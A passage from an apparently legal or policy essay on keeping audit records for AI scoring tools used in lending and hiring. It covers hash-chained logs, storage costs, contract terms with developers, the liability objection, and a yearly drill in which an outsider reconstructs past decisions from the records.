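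*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that supports this kind of deletion. It erases the encrypted details of old entries but leaves their hashes, so the chain still passes its check. Short values can be recovered from their hashes, however. For example, there are only 551 whole-number scores from 300 to 850, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches. Appending a long random number to the score before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the details, prevents this.

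Detailed logs also let managers monitor the reviewers. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers, and propose recording who looks at the logs. Such surveillance can also make the logs less useful. If managers rate reviewers by how long they keep a file open, reviewers will leave files open longer, and that time will no longer indicate how carefully they read.

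Storage costs little. If each record takes two megabytes, 50,000 records a year fill 100 gigabytes, which cost $2 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing ten old versions would cost about $28 a month. Changing the software, training the officers and keeping old models in working order cost far more. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The criticism is fair, particularly on behalf of small deployers.

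### Contract terms

Much of the record may be on the developer's servers. Since the Mobley rulings on customer data, a deployer should expect to have to produce that data itself, and its contract should ensure that it can. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant and scoring data, the results of any bias testing, and the developer's help in litigation. In practice, a deployer could ask for these terms:

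1. The deployer owns every output about its applicants and can export it at any time, with the time, version and settings. This right continues after the contract ends.
2. The developer completes an export within ten days of the deployer's request, including when the deployer needs the data to answer a subpoena.
3. The developer gives 90 days' notice before retiring a version and keeps a restorable copy for as long as the deployer must keep its own records.
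4. When either company learns of a dispute, the developer stops deleting relevant data and allows an expert a limited number of confidential test runs.
5. The developer obtains matching commitments from any company whose model it uses, or tells the deployer that it couldn't.

A small employer may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. Colorado's Act helps a little by requiring developers to give deployers the information reasonably needed for the deployers' notices to applicants. If a developer won't give the deployer a copy of the model, it could at least provide a signed hash of each version, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for companies that can't share their data. An expert could then confirm years later that a restored copy is the version the deployer used, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the model to its customers.

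### The objection that records create liability

A deployer may object that detailed records mainly help the people who sue it. In the loan example, the borrower would have little evidence that the output changed the officer's mind if the record left out the officer's first view and the display time.

Deployers also need records to support a same-decision defence and to rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence. Good records also help deployers find mistakes early. If senior officers had reviewed the 83-second change of mind in March, the lender might have found the debt error before the borrower hired a lawyer.

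This reply doesn't work for every claim, since missing scores usually help a private employer in a federal age case. Self-interest therefore won't lead every deployer to keep a complete record, which is a good reason for retention laws to expressly require keeping the individual output, as California's employment regulations do.

### A yearly reconstruction drill

A company can't be sure its records are adequate until someone unfamiliar with a decision has tried to reconstruct it from the records. Once a year, it should give this task to an outsider, such as an auditor who had no part in building the tool or deciding the cases.

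1. The outsider chooses 20 past refusals from the letters the company sent. Choosing from the decision log would miss any decision that the system failed to record.
2. At least five of the refusals should be more than a year old, and some should involve a version that is no longer in use.
3. Using only the stored records, the outsider answers the questions in the loan table. The reviewers don't help, because in a real dispute they may have left the company or forgotten the case.
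4. The developer restores the old version and runs the original inputs, and the outsider compares the result with the stored output.
5. For each question without an answer, the outsider identifies the missing field and the company or system that should have recorded it.

Zhao proposes a stricter test, though nobody has yet run it on Zhao's method. The organiser starts with complete records that contain known violations, deletes some of the fields and checks whether the auditor notices that a question can no longer be answered. A lender could do this with the loan record by removing the time the officer saw the score. An auditor who still reports that the officer relied on the score is guessing, and a lawyer would expose that in cross-examination.
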